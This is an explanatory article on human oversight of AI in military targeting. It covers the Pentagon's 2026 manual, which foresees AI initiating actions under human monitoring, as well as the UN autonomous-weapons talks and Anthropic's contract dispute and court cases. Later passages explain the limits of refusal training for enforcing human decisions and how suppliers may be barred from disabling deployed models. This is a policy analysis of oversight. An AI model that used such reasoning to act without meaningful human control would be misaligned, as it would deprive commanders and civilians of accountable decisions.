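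NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a new edition of the Pentagon's joint targeting manual, which the military approved in April 2026 but hasn't released. The manual describes a future shift from today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

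A person who monitors is on the loop, and John Hawley, who studied Patriot crews, found that people do this job very badly. The manual does tell the military to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for ethical guidelines for staff who use AI but doesn't give any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future.

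The June memorandum could lead to better measurement. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Those methods could include tests of the people who use a system, but the memorandum doesn't require this. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A targeting program could meet that definition even if its operators rarely noticed mistakes.

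### Allies and the Political Declaration

The United States also leads a voluntary international agreement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued in November 2023. A year later, the Congressional Research Service counted 58 states that had endorsed it. The agreement covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

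Training is sensible to require, but there is little evidence that it works. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but the researchers couldn't show that training was the reason. The declaration also doesn't tell states to check afterwards whether trained staff make fewer mistakes.

British policy uses broader language. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 manual on AI requires "appropriate human oversight", and an earlier policy paper promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Neither phrase requires a person to approve every target. An officer who checks each name for ten minutes and one who supervises a swarm from a distance could both claim to be appropriately involved.

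NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states at the UN talks jointly argued for "meaningful human control", though Australia didn't join them. The difference in wording matters because control implies that the person can change the outcome, whereas someone can be responsible for a decision they had no real chance to change. But even meaningful human control needs a test, because without one a government could say that a reviewer with 20 seconds had it.

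### The UN talks and the Red Cross's limits

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

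Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings were cancelled that week after Russia objected over procedure. The Swiss chair called the mandate a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch dismissed it as putting off the decision.

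The American case against a ban on autonomous weapons is partly about accuracy. According to a 2018 US paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, automated identification and engagement could hit military targets more precisely and harm fewer civilians. That might be true of a weapon that recognises warships at sea, where few other objects look similar. It is much less certain in a town, where no published test has compared autonomous weapons with people on the same cases.

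The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In its 2021 position, it proposed limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, and on its use where civilians are present. It also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapon effectively and switch it off in time.

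These limits would make some mistakes less likely in the first place. If a weapon may attack only radar stations in an empty area for an hour, it has few chances to kill a civilian. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would also require a person to select every human target. But it wouldn't stop software from scoring thousands of residents and presenting those with the highest scores for approval. The Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons, so even a strong treaty might not restrict the reported use of Lavender.

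### What the AI companies allow

Four American companies have supplied the Pentagon with large language models under different terms. By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their own restrictions for the military's unclassified systems. A senior official said one of the three had agreed to allow any lawful use for classified work as well. Google had dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons a year earlier.

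At the end of February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement for classified networks and said the agreement recognised human responsibility for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons. Responsibility is a weaker condition than approval, because under Directive 3000.09 a commander can be responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets.

Anthropic, which signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

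Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considers lawful, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Pentagon officials worried about relying on a model that the supplier might not let them use in an emergency. Their position also has a democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president who orders a bad policy but have no say over who runs an AI company.

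Anthropic's best reply is that a model can be unreliable even when its use is lawful. US policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, so allowing "any lawful use" would let the Pentagon decide by its own reading of "appropriate" judgement. A company may also know about failures in its model that the customer hasn't discovered. But the company has no special knowledge of how a weapon crew would work with the model, and a general ban would apply even where tests showed that an autonomous system made fewer mistakes than people.

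The Pentagon claims that it always keeps a human in the loop, but it can change this policy, and it anticipates completely autonomous systems in its new targeting manual. A contract with Anthropic's condition would have bound the Pentagon even if the policy changed, which is presumably why Anthropic wanted the condition and the Pentagon refused it.

In February, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals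 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. These judges held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," and didn't doubt the company's intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

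The appeals court's ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Judge Lin's decision remained in force after the ruling, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal. The appeals court decided how far the Pentagon's legal powers extend, without deciding whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

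The dispute also barely affected ordinary targeting support. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons but not to software that sorts intelligence for a person, and staff could use Claude within Maven during the war with Iran. Either side's terms would have allowed a model to summarise an outdated file on the Minab site for an officer who then approved the strike.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

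When a business uses a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier can usually look for forbidden requests and close the account. On a classified network, the military controls who can see the prompts and outputs, so the supplier has only the access the military grants. The exact arrangements for targeting software aren't public.

The Pentagon's recent rules for AI coding tools give some idea of what it might require for targeting. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, suppliers of tools that help programmers write proprietary software must guarantee by contract that they won't share government data and prompts, and must let designated authorities audit how people use the tools. If similar terms apply to targeting, the supplier's own staff might learn of a breach only from the Pentagon or the press.

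Before delivering a model, a supplier can also train it to refuse certain tasks. This could work when someone openly asks the model to steer an armed drone. It works badly for enforcing a rule that a person must make the final decision, because that decision comes after the model has answered. If an officer asks for a summary of 20 documents about a building, the request looks the same whether an analyst will spend an hour checking the summary or another program will send the building's coordinates to a launcher.

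The June memorandum restricts suppliers further. The White House wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. That would prevent a company from using a remote switch to enforce its terms. It would also help reviewers, because analysts who have spent months learning where a model goes wrong could lose much of that knowledge if the supplier replaced the model overnight with a version that makes different mistakes.

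Under the same memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is narrower, since it requires a pattern of conduct. But a company that wanted government contracts would still have a strong reason not to risk losing them by seeking such limits.

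### The rules compared

The table sets out what each rule or proposal would require in practice. "Not specified" refers to the main provisions described above.

| Rule or proposal | Who must decide | At which step | With what information | Must anyone measure whether people catch errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators, to an "appropriate" degree | Use of the weapon, not necessarily each strike | System status and a clear interface | Not in its policy rules |
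| US targeting manual, 2026 | Commanders stay responsible | A person initiates now, but may only monitor later | Not specified | Not specified |
| Senate defence bill | People, to an "appropriate" degree | Planning an attack | Not specified | No, but the Pentagon must report incidents |
| Political Declaration | Trained users and approvers | Use or approval of military AI | Knowledge of the system's limits | Not specified |
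| British policy | People, as the context requires | Depends on the context | Not specified | Not specified |
| Red Cross proposal | A person, if the target is a person | Selecting the target, with supervision of other autonomous attacks | Enough to supervise and intervene | Not specified |
| Anthropic's position | A person | The final decision to use force | Not specified | Not specified |
| "Any lawful use" | Whoever law and policy require | Whatever law and policy require | Whatever law and policy require | Not specified |

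The Pentagon could measure how often crews using its own weapons approve wrong targets, without waiting for a treaty or a new law. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers could add known wrong targets to those tests and record which ones the crew approved. They could do the same for decision-support systems, which the directive doesn't cover.
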